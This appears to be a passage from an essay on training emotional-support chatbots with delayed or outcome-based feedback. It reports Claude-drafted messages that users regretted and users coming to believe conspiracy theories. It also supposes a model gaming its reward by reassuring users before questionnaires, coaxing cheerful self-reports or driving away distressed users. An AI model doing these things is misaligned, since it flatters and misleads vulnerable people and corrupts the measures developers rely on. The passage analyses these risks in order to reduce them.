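People sometimes regret advice they liked at first. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users sent partners, relatives or others messages that Claude had drafted or coached. The users often regretted it, and some said "it wasn't me". Asking them the next day would have revealed failures that a thumbs-up on the draft would have recorded as successes.

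A small change in users' preferences could have a large effect on the model. If users would choose the endorsing reply in 55% of comparisons on the day but only 48% a month later, training on the later choices would leave the model endorsing 31% of the time instead of 88%. But if unhappy users have left by then, the later feedback comes mostly from satisfied ones, and a few points of bias could reverse the result.

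Later feedback also can't correct a mistake the person still believes. Of the roughly 50 users who came to accept conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs in their conversations with Claude, most still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. A chatbot that talks to the man every evening about his sister's motives could likewise shape the opinion he gives a month later. Developers should therefore ask about specific events, such as whether he has spoken to her, as well as whether the advice was good. None of these researchers trained a model on delayed feedback, so the argument for it is based on what users regretted.

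### Rewarding outcomes

The most ambitious remedy is to reward a model when people get better. The 2024 experiments offer some evidence for this approach, since training on correct answers had fewer side effects than training on the imperfect reward. They also suggest a commercial obstacle: if better support doesn't raise user ratings, a developer who chooses releases by those ratings may discard the version that helps people more.

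Emotional support can't be checked with tests the way a program can, and its outcomes are noisy. Suppose one style of reply improves people's symptoms by 0.05 standard deviations more than another. If we compare two random users, one given each style, the one who got the better style will be doing better only 51.4% of the time. We would need about 10,000 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many, if enough of them agreed to report on their health.

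A model could also raise its reward without helping anyone. It might reassure people just before they fill in the questionnaire, or persuade them to describe the same symptoms more cheerfully. If the reward counted only those who finished the programme, the model could improve the average by driving away the most distressed users. Developers can reduce these risks by assigning users to versions at random, counting everyone who started, and having someone other than the chatbot ask the questions.

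Using a measure as a training reward makes it less useful for evaluating the model. If a developer trains a model to lower people's scores on an anxiety questionnaire, a lower score could mean that people are less anxious or only that they answer differently. The developer needs evidence that wasn't used in training, such as a clinician's interview or whether a user resat an exam.
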